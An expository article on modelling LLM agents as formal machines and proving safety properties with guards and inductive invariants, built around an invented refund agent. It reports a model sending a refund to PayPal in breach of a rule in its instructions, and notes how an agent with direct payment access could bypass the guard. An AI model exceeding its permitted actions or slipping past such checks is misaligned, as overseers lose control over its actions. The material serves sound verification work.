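# Formal models of AI systems and what they can prove

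## What does it mean to describe an AI system as a formal machine?

A formal model of an AI system describes it mathematically as a tuple, which is an ordered list of parts. The parts are the system's possible inputs, its possible outputs, what it keeps in memory, and the rule for how it changes from one moment to the next. Engineers have described circuits this way since the 1950s, and from the 1970s computer scientists used much the same method for programs that run side by side and share data. The AI systems now described this way are mostly agents. An agent combines a language model, which takes text and returns text, with an ordinary program called the orchestrator. The orchestrator calls the model, keeps the records, and carries out or blocks the actions proposed in the model's text, such as a refund or a change to a file.

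Describing a system as a tuple makes it possible to prove some statements about it for every run, whereas testing covers only the runs somebody tried. The proof applies to the tuple, however, so somebody still has to argue that the tuple resembles the software.

### From a circuit with memory to the general tuple

The simplest machine of this kind comes from George Mealy, whose *A Method for Synthesizing Sequential Circuits* (1955) dealt with circuits that have storage. A circuit without storage just translates each input into an output. With storage, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and Mealy remarked that this makes the designer's job far harder. A Mealy machine has six parts:

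- S, a finite set of states;
- s₀, the start state, which is a member of S;
- X, a finite set of inputs;
- Y, a finite set of outputs;
- a transition function S × X → S, which takes a state and an input and gives the next state;
- an output function S × X → Y, which takes the same pair and gives the output.

A machine that reads 0s and 1s and outputs 1 whenever the digit changes, and 0 otherwise, needs three states: nothing read yet, last digit 0, and last digit 1. On the stream 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 it outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The third and fourth inputs are both 1, but the outputs differ because the machine is in a different state when it reads each one. Past inputs affect the machine only through what its state records.

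A few minor changes turn this machine into a model of an agent. The transition and output functions take the same inputs, so they can merge into one function δ : S × X → S × Y, which gives the next state and the output together. The *Mealy machine* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference, opens with this single-function version. The sets can also be infinite. A chatbot that stores its whole conversation has no largest state, and even when a limit exists, ignoring it is often simpler. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, compares this to arithmetic, where schools teach children an infinite set of integers because a finite one would be more complicated.

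Sometimes the current state does not determine the next one. If two programs share a buffer, either may act first, and the modeler usually wants to allow both orders. The function is then replaced by a transition relation, which is the set of permitted pairs of state and next state. One state may have several successors. A system described this way is a transition system.

The constraints, C, specify which actions the system may carry out in each state. Strictly speaking, C is redundant, since one could write δ so that forbidden actions do nothing. But listing the constraints separately lets people read, debate and change them without touching the rest of the model. When the orchestrator checks a proposed action against C before carrying it out, that check is called a guard.

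### A box that nobody opens

The remaining part, O, holds the oracles, an idea older than Mealy's circuits. Alan Turing introduced it in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). His ordinary machines follow a table that gives a move for every internal configuration. Turing added one configuration, o, that the table does not cover. When the machine enters o with a formula marked off, "a kind of oracle as it were" outside the machine answers a particular yes-or-no question about the formula. The machine then moves to one configuration if the answer is yes and another if it is no, and goes back to following the table.

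Turing did not describe the oracle further, except to say that it could not be a machine, but he still proved results about the machines that use it. For example, none of them can take the description of an arbitrary machine of this kind and determine whether it prints digits forever.

A language model differs from Turing's oracle in most respects. It is itself a machine, it is often wrong, and it may answer the same question differently from one call to the next. But as with the oracle, the formal model leaves out how the answer is produced. It specifies only what the orchestrator sends and what the orchestrator does with the answer. How much to assume about the answers is a separate decision. For example, one could allow any answer at all, or assume that answers are drawn from some probability distribution.

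*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) stays close to Turing's idea, defining an "agentic machine" as a triple (S, p, h). The function p turns a state in S into a prompt for the model. The function h takes the state and the model's response and returns the next state, a signal that the run has halted, or a marker for a computation that runs forever without reaching another model call. Each transition contains exactly one model call. O'Connor's theorems depend only on which prompts and responses are possible, so they hold both for a model that always gives the same answer and for one that answers at random.

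The box can represent more than a language model. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) models each input as the next item in a single sequence of oracle answers, whether it is a model's response, a tool's output or a decision that a human types at a terminal. Fixing that sequence fully determines the run.

With the oracles in place, the general tuple is

M = (X, Y, S, s₀, δ, C, O),

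where δ now takes a state, an input and the oracles' responses, and gives the next state and the output.

Other researchers include different components in their models. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) uses a tuple of states, observations, memory, tools and a policy. The states belong to the surrounding environment, of which the agent sees only part. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the system as a language model, a tool runner with its own state, and a runtime that passes text between them. Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, also record the evidence and the authority behind each event. No single choice is correct, but each limits what can be proved, because a theorem can only be about what the tuple contains. Kamath and colleagues include the tools' state for this reason. A rule about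 where a refund may go depends on how the customer paid, and that fact may never come up in the agent's exchanges with its tools.

### One step, in order

A single step of M goes like this.

1. The orchestrator reads an input x from X.
2. From x and the current state s it forms a query for an oracle. For a language model the query is a prompt.
3. The oracle returns a response. The orchestrator parses it into a proposed action, or finds that it does not parse.
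4. The orchestrator checks the proposed action against C in state s.
5. It carries out the action or refuses it, and δ gives the new state. Some actions need a second query at this point, for example to a database.
6. It emits an output y from Y.

Researchers can choose how much a single transition covers. O'Connor treats everything between two model calls as one transition, whereas Kamath and colleagues have separate rules for prompting the model, turning its text into a tool call, and running the tool.

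The position of the check in this order can determine whether the agent follows a rule. Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a standard set of simulated customer-service tasks. One shop rule in τ-bench allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. In one task, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, had the rule in its standing instructions but tried to send the money to PayPal anyway. In terms of the tuple, a rule in the instructions is part of the query at step 2, so it may influence the response but doesn't limit what δ does with it. When Kamath and colleagues put the same rule into a check at step 4, the agent refused the refund and passed the customer to a human.

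All of this assumes that people write δ in advance. O'Connor built a system where they mostly do not. The software runs the model's response as a program, which determines what the next prompt will contain and what the system will remember. O'Connor proved that from a state where the response is run this way, a suitable response can produce any next state the machine has, whereas the model in an ordinary agent can only select from a fixed set of next states. The self-programmed design can still have limits, but they must be set at a lower level. For example, the user decides whether programs get any functions for writing files.

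### The refund agent

One example is an invented agent that handles refunds for one customer of an online shop. Each refund is a multiple of $10, up to $100. The agent may call its language model at most 20 times. It must not issue a refund before the customer has passed an identity check, and total refunds must never exceed $100. Its tuple is as follows.

- X is the set of all chat transcripts. The customer's chat window sends the whole conversation with every message, so the conversation arrives as input and the orchestrator does not have to store it.
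- Y consists of text replies, notices about the identity check, payments of $10 to $100, refusals, and a handover to a human.
- S is the set of triples (v, t, k). Here v is 1 if the customer has passed the identity check and 0 if not, t is the total refunded in dollars (0, 10, 20 and so on), and k is the number of model calls left, from 20 down to 0.
- s₀ = (0, 0, 20).
- C always allows replies and identity checks. It allows a refund of a dollars in state (v, t, k) only if v = 1 and t + a ≤ 100.
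- O contains two oracles, the language model and an identity service. The service receives the personal details from the transcript and answers yes or no.

The transition function δ depends on what the model's text proposes:

| Proposal | Condition | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | none | (v, t, k − 1) | the reply |
| Identity check | service answers yes | (1, t, k − 1) | identity confirmed |
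| Identity check | service answers no | (v, t, k − 1) | identity not confirmed |
| Refund of a dollars | C allows it | (v, t + a, k − 1) | payment of a dollars |
| Refund of a dollars | C forbids it | (v, t, k − 1) | refusal |
| Anything else, such as a refund of $35 | none | (v, t, k − 1) | refusal |

When k = 0, the orchestrator makes no further calls. The state does not change, and the output is a handover to a human.

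The total t deliberately has no upper limit in S. If S included only states with totals of at most $100, the spending rule would be true by definition, and proving it would not show whether the guard works.

A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run. Here is a short one, from the start state (0, 0, 20):

| Step | Newest message in the transcript | Proposal | Guard | State afterwards | Output |
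|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wants $60 back for a broken kettle | refund $60 | refuses, v = 0 | (0, 0, 19) | refusal |
| 2 | gives email address and postcode | identity check | allows; service answers yes | (1, 0, 18) | identity confirmed |
| 3 | repeats the request | refund $60 | allows | (1, 60, 17) | payment of $60 |
| 4 | wants $50 more for a cracked bowl | refund $50 | refuses, 110 > 100 | (1, 60, 16) | refusal |
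| 5 | settles for $40 | refund $40 | allows | (1, 100, 15) | payment of $40 |

### Invariants, safety and liveness

An invariant is a statement that is true in every state the system can reach. For the refund agent, "the total is at most $100" should be an invariant.

The standard way to prove an invariant grew out of a method that Robert Floyd published in 1967 for programs with a single process. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, generalized it to several processes, and a few other researchers published essentially equivalent methods around the same time. In Lamport's opening example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes them out. The claim is that the number of messages always stays between 0 and b. The two processes can interleave in too many ways to test them all. Lamport's proof instead checks that the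 starting state satisfies the condition and that any single step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that does. In practice, the condition usually has to include more than the claim, with enough detail to specify where each process is in its program.

Lamport later called a condition that passes this test an inductive invariant. The second check has to succeed from every state that satisfies the condition, including states that no run ever reaches. The refund agent has 2 × 11 × 21 = 462 states in which the total is $100 or less. The identity rule excludes the 210 in which an unverified customer has received money, which leaves 252. The agent can reach only 231 of these. The other 21 would need more steps than the agent has taken. For example, (1, 50, 19) has a verified customer and a payment after a single model call. A proof that covers all 252 includes 21 states it doesn't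 need to, but it can be written without working out which states are reachable.

The same 1977 paper introduced the distinction between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave the now-standard definition of liveness, along with a definition of safety. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a run that has finished repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

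P is a safety property if every run that violates P has some finite beginning whose continuations all violate P too. This means that a violation happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone later. "No refund precedes verification" is a safety property. If step 7 of a trace refunds $30 to an unverified customer, the first seven steps are enough to show the violation.

That rule concerns the order of two events, but it can be written as an invariant, which is a condition on one state at a time. The agent's state records both events, and neither v nor t ever decreases, so the rule is equivalent to "if v = 0 then t = 0". Lamport notes that any safety property can be written as an invariant if the state has enough extra variables.

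A property P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P. "The agent eventually stops calling its model" is a liveness property because, however many calls a finite trace contains, the next one could be the last, so no finite trace can violate it. Limiting the number of calls, as in "The agent makes at most 20 model calls", gives a safety property instead, because any finite trace with a 21st call violates it.

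A proof of a safety property uses an invariant. A proof of a liveness property uses what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which means finding some quantity that cannot keep falling forever. In the refund agent, that quantity is k. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of a run is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program terminates with the right answer" combines "it never stops with a wrong answer" and "it stops".

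### What a proof about the tuple claims

Suppose somebody proves that the refund agent never pays out more than $100. The full theorem is that t ≤ 100 in every state M can reach from (0, 0, 20), for any sequence of transcripts, any text the language model might return and any answers from the identity service. No later discovery about the language model can overturn this, because the definition of M doesn't restrict what the model returns.

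However, the theorem is about t, which is a number in the orchestrator's records. It equals the money that left the shop's account only if the payment software sends each refund exactly once. M also describes a single run, so a customer who opens two chat windows starts two runs, each with its own t, and can collect $200 without contradicting the theorem. The proof assumes that the tuple fits the deployed program, which has to be checked through engineering and testing.

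The flag v has the same limitation. It records that the identity service returned yes, which doesn't guarantee that the right person is at the keyboard. τ-bench requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity by email address, or by name and zip code. Kamath and colleagues formalize the email version by allowing an order lookup only if an earlier search by email found a user and the order belongs to that user. A stranger who knows the customer's email address and order number can also meet this condition.

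*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) distinguishes semantic verification from computational verification. Semantic verification would show that an output is right about the world, for instance that a diagnosis is correct. It would need a formal description of the world, and Koomullil does not attempt it. Computational verification shows that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs the system received, for example that the evidence covers exactly 82.3% of the weighted claims in an answer. That figure rests on the assumption that the software correctly judged which claims the evidence supports, so any mistake in those judgments carries over into the figure.

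Koomullil's remedy is to name such assumptions explicitly. The certificates are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and Lean can list everything a given theorem relies on. Five of the named assumptions concern judgments that no proof in the system can replace, such as whether one sentence paraphrases another or whether the software has split an answer correctly into separate claims. A reader who doubts one of these five can find the certificates that depend on it and reject them.

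## How should the language model itself be represented?

The tuple M treats the language model as an oracle but leaves open which answers the oracle may give. Whoever writes the tuple has to decide that, because a proof about M covers only the answers that M allows. Published models mostly use one of four representations:

- A fixed function returns the same text every time it gets the same prompt.
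- A stationary stochastic oracle draws its answer at random, from a probability distribution that depends only on the prompt.
- An agentic oracle can also keep a memory that the orchestrator cannot see, and can change files, databases and other things while it works on its answer.
- An arbitrary oracle may return any text at all.

The assumptions get weaker down the list.

### A fixed function from text to text

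*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) presents a small formal language for describing agents. A model call in λ_A has the type Str → Str, meaning it takes a string and returns a string. Liu covers only models running at temperature 0 and leaves a probabilistic version for later work.

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A separate routine then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the routine always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always leads to the same text.

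Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, rely on this kind of repeatability to check an agent exhaustively. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice without falling into a hole, and two moves in three slip sideways. Their tool turns a position s into a prompt, passes the prompt to the model f, and parses the reply into a move:

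π(s) = parse(f(prompt(s))).

The tool does this once for every position the agent can reach. It then passes the resulting table of moves and slip probabilities to a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities, such as the probability of ending up in a hole. The result is correct only if the language model would give the same reply when queried again. Gross and colleagues ensure this by running models on their own machine and fixing the random seed.

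Models on shared servers are less repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

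This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. If the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference is enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The answer is still a function, but it depends on how busy the server is as well as on the prompt, and the orchestrator controls only the prompt.

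Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, this raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a similar option in SGLang, a program for serving models, slows the server by about 34% on average. SGLang users can set a seed for each request, which makes answers repeatable at higher temperatures too. The model is then a fixed function of the prompt and the seed.

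An operator who accepts the overhead can therefore run the model as a fixed function, but it isn't safe to assume that someone else's server does. A proof that relies on the fixed function also holds only for one set of weights and one setup, since a different chip or software version may round differently.

### A stationary stochastic oracle

Wang (2024), in *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing*, proposed putting AI models in the place of Turing's oracle. The full definition came two years later, when Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing*, described a machine that is now called the Stochastic-Oracle Turing Machine. It is a pair (P, O):

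- P is a probabilistic Turing machine, an idealized computer that can also flip coins. It does the orchestrator's job.
- O is a family of probability distributions {D_q}, one for each possible query q. Each D_q gives the probability of every possible response.

When P writes a query q, the oracle draws a response r from D_q and writes it back, and P continues. P has no other access to D_q. A developer may not know D_q but can estimate it by sending the same query many times.

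Stationarity means that the same query always has the same D_q, but it doesn't settle whether one answer is independent of the next. Suppose the refund agent's model gives a useless answer to a certain prompt 10% of the time, and the orchestrator tries the prompt 20 times. The chance that all 20 answers are useless is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but 10% if the server stores its first answer and keeps returning it. *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (Wang, 2026) calls the first case a fresh-response oracle and the second a cached-response oracle.

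In the token complexity paper, Wang defines an intermediate condition called fast error decay. If the same query is sent twice with m other calls in between, the covariance between the scores of the two answers must be at most C·e^(−λm), for some positive constants C and λ. Retries that are close together may then share a mistake, and only distant ones give nearly unrelated scores.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) assumes that its oracle's answers are fully independent, even when the same question is repeated. The oracle answers 0 or 1 and can represent a search engine, a sensor or a human judge. Independence is a strong assumption for a human judge, because people tend to remember what they said the first time.

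Hidden memory can break stationarity. Some chat products keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, so the same prompt may have a different distribution of answers next week. Memory that the orchestrator includes in the query doesn't break stationarity, because the longer query has its own D_q. The refund agent works this way, since the whole transcript arrives with every message. In the paper on cached and fresh responses, Wang also lets the distribution depend on the task's input and on all earlier queries and responses in the run. This covers memory within a run, but not notes from another customer's conversation.

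Stationarity can hold even when some of the model's machinery is hidden. Many language models send each query to a few of their many internal sub-networks, called experts, and the caller cannot see which. If the model chose combination b with a fixed probability π_b, the overall distribution would be the weighted average of the distributions for each combination, Σ π_b D_q^b, which still depends only on q. Stationarity fails if the hidden condition persists from one call to the next or drifts over time. Server traffic probably drifts a little, because afternoons are busier than nights.

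Model updates are a more serious problem. When a provider replaces a model but keeps its name, every D_q may change, and any error rate measured earlier is out of date. Developers can request a specific version where the provider offers one, or run an open-weight model themselves. They can also prove the theorem for every oracle that gives a useful answer at least, say, 90% of the time. That theorem still holds after an update, but someone has to measure whether the new model reaches 90%.

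### Opening the box: the model as a Markov chain

Some researchers directly model the token-by-token process, described above, that produces the distribution D_q. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A language model can read only a limited number of recent tokens, its context window, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the contents of this window form a Markov chain. The state is the whole window rather than the last token alone, because the probabilities for the next token usually depend on earlier tokens too. Once the window is full, each step drops the oldest token and adds a new one at the end.

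Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, worked out what follows from this. For a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the states are all the texts of up to K tokens, roughly T^K of them. They proved that the chain has exactly one stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies that the process approaches whatever the prompt was. The reason is that the model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so any full window can turn into any other within K steps. Their bound on the speed is as follows. After n tokens, the probability of being in a given state differs from its long-run value by at most

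(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps.

One test of this used a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The model settled after 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but it had not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. At temperature 0 the argument fails because each window has only one successor, so the text ends up repeating in a loop, and different prompts may lead to different loops.

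Because the number of states is finite, a computer could in principle list and check them all, but in practice there are far too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, which is short by current standards, give 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 full windows. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. The convergence bound is also too weak to be useful. The probabilities of all those windows add up to 1, so the smallest, ε, is at most 10^−5000. For the bound to fall to even one half, the model would have to fill its window more than 10^4999 times. Zekri and colleagues set ε to one in a million when comparing the toy model with full-size ones, but no full-size model could have an ε anywhere near that large.

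Most of these windows are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of meaningful ones at about T·b^(K−1), where b is the typical number of tokens that could sensibly come next. But even if b were only 2, the example above would have about 10^305 states.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, cut the chain down much further. Their tool starts from a given text and at each step follows only the most likely next tokens, until these cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. All other tokens go into a single "other" branch that ends there. For "The player won because", they followed the model Mistral-7B for five tokens, with a share of 80% and a maximum of 15 tokens per step. This took about 255,000 states and 13 hours of computing, and gave a 3.65% chance of a continuation that leans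 male. That figure is only a lower bound, because the discarded branches may contain male-leaning text too. Keeping 80% at each of five steps can leave as little as a third of the total probability, or less where the 15-token maximum applies. The result also depends on the exact wording, as replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" gave clearly higher probabilities than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

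Another option is to use coarser states. In an experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) treats each word that the agent produced as a state. Within a group of 630 of the 645 states, the agent could get from any state to any other in some number of steps. A chain of that size is easy to analyze, but it describes the agent correctly only if the next word depends only on the current one.

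The refund agent's state includes only v, t and k, and none of the text, so 252 states were enough for the inductive invariant. The language model behind the agent may have far more than 10^5000 states.

### An agentic oracle

Some systems that an orchestrator can call are agents themselves. A coding agent such as Claude Code may search through files, run tests and edit code before it returns one message. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, models such systems in two parts. The environment is a six-tuple (E, A, O, f, g, e₀):

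- E is the set of environment states, for example all possible contents of a folder of code.
- A is the set of actions, such as applying a patch or deleting a file.
- O is the set of observations, such as a directory listing or a test report. (The letter no longer stands for oracles.)
- f : E × A → E gives the next state after an action. An action that cannot be carried out leaves the state as it was.
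- g : E → O gives what an observer can see in each state.
- e₀ is the initial state.

The oracle has a set H of hidden states and an initial hidden state h₀. When it receives a query q in hidden state h and environment state e, it goes through some internal sequence of model calls, tool calls and actions. It then returns a response r to the orchestrator and enters a new hidden state h′, which the orchestrator never sees. Wang writes Π_{q,h,e} for the probability distribution over the pairs (r, h′).

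Suppose the orchestrator sends "fix the failing test" twice. By the second time, the files have changed and the agent may have kept notes from its first attempt, so the same query now has a different distribution over responses. If H has only one member and nothing in the environment or the machinery changes except through the query, the agentic oracle reduces to a stationary one.

In the other direction, Wang proved that if the agent is built on a stationary oracle and its full program is available, an orchestrator can run that program itself, call the oracle directly, and produce the same changes in the environment with the same probabilities. The only difference is that the hidden state moves into the orchestrator's records. But Wang considers it often unrealistic to assume access to the full program, because commercial agents rely on private tools and memory that outsiders cannot reach.

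The model covers only deterministic environments, because f is a function. It can represent a folder of code that nobody else is editing, but not a live website, which may change between two identical requests or time out on one of them.

An agentic oracle can act before it answers, which is the important difference for safety. The refund agent's guard checks proposals in the model's text. If the shop replaced the model with an agent that had its own access to the payment system, that agent could send money during a call without a proposal ever reaching the guard. Wang's further results on actions that cannot be undone belong with the question of how likely a pipeline is to finish.

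### An arbitrary oracle

A language model can be represented as an arbitrary oracle, which may return any text to any query, whatever it returned before. No probabilities are assigned to the texts, and a transition from s to s′ is possible if at least one text would cause it. This representation covers a broken model, one that an attacker has taken over through a planted instruction, and future models. O'Connor's theorems about self-programmed agents also use no probabilities.

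Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, propose a similar idea. In their model, the orchestrator permits certain actions in each state, and the language model picks one at random. They separate the question of which traces can occur from how likely each one is. For the first question, they assume that every permitted action has a nonzero probability, so the exact probabilities don't matter. This can lead to false alarms, because a real model might never take some of the permitted actions.

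Their framework also allows some choices to be random and others to be left open. A model checker can then compute the highest probability of failure over all the ways of making the open choices. For example, suppose the refund agent's identity service wrongly accepts a stranger once in 1,000 checks, independently each time, and the language model may do anything. The worst thing the model can do is request an identity check on all 20 calls, which gives the stranger a probability of 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of passing at least once. Calculating this figure requires an error rate for the identity service but not for the language model.

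### What carries over from one representation to another

The four representations are nested. A fixed function is a stationary oracle that assigns probability 1 to one text. A stationary oracle is an agentic oracle with a single hidden state and no environment. An arbitrary oracle could return any text that an agentic oracle returns.

So a safety property proved for an arbitrary oracle also holds for the other three. In any run with a stationary oracle, for example, the model returns a sequence of texts that an arbitrary oracle could also have returned, so the proof already covers that run. If an agentic oracle has write access, its actions can cause harm that its text doesn't show, so the proof must allow it to take any action within its reach as well as return any text.

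No similar argument works in the opposite direction, because a safety proof for one fixed function may fail as soon as the model gives a different answer than that function.

For the refund agent, the results look like this:

| Claim | Fixed function | Stationary oracle | Agentic oracle | Arbitrary oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded refunds never exceed $100 | true | true | true if it cannot edit the records | true |
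| The agent makes at most 20 model calls | true | true | true if it cannot edit the records | true |
| A verified customer with a valid claim gets paid | one run settles it for a given conversation | has a probability that repeated runs can estimate | has a probability that may change between runs | false |

The claim in the last row is a liveness property, meaning that it requires something good to happen. Such properties usually fail for arbitrary oracles, since an oracle can just reply "Hello" 20 times. The exceptions are properties that the orchestrator can guarantee alone, such as the refund agent stopping when k runs out. Even this requires each call to return, which Liu also assumes for λ_A's termination results. If an oracle never replied, an orchestrator without a time limit would wait forever.

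A stationary oracle with fresh responses allows a weaker kind of liveness. If every call has the same positive chance of a useful answer and there is no limit on calls, a useful answer eventually comes with probability 1. A run in which it never comes is still possible but has probability 0. With an agentic oracle, even this guarantee can fail, because the oracle's hidden state may get worse. If the chance of a useful answer is 1/2 on the first call, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the probability that no useful answer ever comes is about 29%.

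## What can be proved if the model may output anything?

When the language model is an arbitrary oracle, a proof can rely only on what the orchestrator does with the model's text. This is often enough to prove safety properties. The standard method is still Lamport's, which is to find an inductive invariant, a condition that holds in the start state and that every permitted step preserves. By induction, every reachable state satisfies it.

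### The proof for the refund agent

The refund agent's state (v, t, k) records whether the customer is verified, the total refunded and the number of model calls left. The agent's two rules together give this condition:

t ≤ 100, and if v = 0 then t = 0.

Without a guard, 20 calls could pay out at most 20 × $100 = $2,000. So t has 201 conceivable values, and there are 2 × 201 × 21 = 8,442 combinations of v, t and k. The condition allows 252 of them, and the proof has to show that the agent never leaves that set.

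The start state (0, 0, 20) satisfies the condition because t = 0. For the step, take any state (v, t, k) that satisfies it. If k = 0, nothing changes. Otherwise the model returns some text, and there are six cases:

- A reply changes only k, which the condition does not mention.
- A successful identity check sets v to 1 and leaves t alone. The total is still at most 100, and the other half of the condition applies only when v = 0.
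- A failed identity check changes only k.
- A refund of a dollars that the guard allows raises the total to t + a. The guard allows it only if v = 1 and t + a ≤ 100, so the new state satisfies both halves.
- A refund that the guard forbids changes only k.
- Any other text changes only k.

This completes the proof. It covers every text the model could return, because the last case includes any text the other cases don't. It also covers every answer from the identity service.

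Without the guard, any refund goes through from any state, and the line about allowed refunds fails. The other lines still hold. From (0, 0, 20), a $60 refund leads to (0, 60, 19), where an unverified customer has received money. From (1, 60, 17), a $50 refund leads to (1, 110, 16), which is over the limit. The unguarded agent can reach 4,041 of the 8,442 combinations, and 3,810 of those break at least one rule.

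The refund agent is an easy case because its rules are already inductive. Suppose the orchestrator also stored the remaining allowance r, starting at 100, and the guard checked a ≤ r instead of t + a ≤ 100. The agent would behave exactly as before, but "t ≤ 100" would no longer pass the step check. No run reaches the state with t = 60 and r = 100, but that state satisfies the condition, and a $100 refund from there gives t = 160. Adding "t + r = 100 and r ≥ 0" to the condition repairs the proof, since each refund raises t and lowers r by the same amount. In larger systems, finding such additions is usually most of the work of the proof.

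### Evidence that goes out of date

Once the refund agent's customer is verified, v stays at 1 for the rest of the run, but many agents rely on facts that can stop being true. The main example in Alglave and Cousot is an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message that the check passed is still in the agent's context, but it applies only to the old draft, so submitting the new one on that basis would be unjustified.

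Alglave and Cousot handle this by requiring each proposed action to cite earlier events in the trace as evidence. A piece of evidence counts only if no later event has invalidated it. In the worked example, the agent may mark a draft as ready only with current evidence that Oma chose the UK renewal route, her picture passed, the form is complete, and she confirmed the draft. She then makes an edit that invalidates the form check, so the guard rejects the agent's next attempt to mark the draft as ready and gives the outdated evidence as the reason. The agent then needs a new picture check, form check and confirmation.

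Whatever the language model returns, the guard also checks that the claims in a message have support, that the agent has the authority it needs, and that the action fits the current draft. In the example, the model can output either of two claims from the same context, that the first draft is ready or that the second one is. The guard accepts the supported claim and rejects the other.

Their theorem on guarded runs needs three assumptions:

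- The guard accepts a step only if it passes all the checks.
- The policy permits every step that passes the checks.
- The record of each event matches what the component actually did.

In every guarded run, the policy then permits every step that the system controls. This holds because the policy restricts only the system's own steps, so the first violation in a run would have to be one of those, and the guard would have stopped it. The theorem puts no limits on the user or the outside world, so Oma can edit her form whenever she likes.

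### What the guard cannot see

Suppose Oma edits the form before the agent marks it as ready, and nothing records the edit. Marking the first draft as ready is now wrong, though it would have been right without the edit. The guard's observations are the same in both cases, so it has to accept in both or reject in both.

Alglave and Cousot worked out the best that a guard can do. Given a set of possible worlds that is sure to include the real one, the most permissive sound guard accepts an action only if it is acceptable in every world in the set that would produce the current observations. A guard that accepted anything more would be wrong in at least one of those worlds. Adding worlds to the set as a precaution can make the guard refuse more actions, but never fewer. A guard can accept all the acceptable actions and no others exactly when the same actions are acceptable in all worlds that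 produce the same observations.

The same reasoning applies to the customer who opens two chat windows and collects $100 in each. The shop presumably wants to limit refunds per customer, not per chat. A guard that can read only its own total t cannot rule out that another window has already paid out $100, so the most permissive sound guard under this rule would refuse every refund. If the guard could look up the customer's total in the payment records, and no other window could pay in the meantime, it could decide every case correctly.

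So somebody has to choose which services the guard can query. Alglave and Cousot proved that deciding whether k services are enough is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The chosen services must together separate every pair of worlds in which the action is acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. A service separates a pair if it gives a different answer in each world. This is Set Cover, the problem of deciding whether k sets from a given collection cover everything. No known method solves it quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

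The result holds even if every service answers only yes or no and the action is unacceptable in just one world. But it concerns the worst case. With 12 candidate services, a computer can try all 4,096 combinations. A single service that reports edits is enough for marking Oma's draft as ready.

### One gatekeeper for several agents

Outdated information causes similar trouble when several agents share a budget. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, from June 2026, gives the example of a system with $100,000 to spend. Agent A can spend $45,000 or nothing, and agent B can spend $60,000 or nothing. Either purchase alone fits the budget, but if both agents buy at the same moment, they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this write skew.

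In the paper's proposed architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. Ordinary code called the meta-agent takes the proposals one at a time, checks the state that would result against a list of invariants, and commits the change only if they all hold. It therefore rejects whichever purchase comes second.

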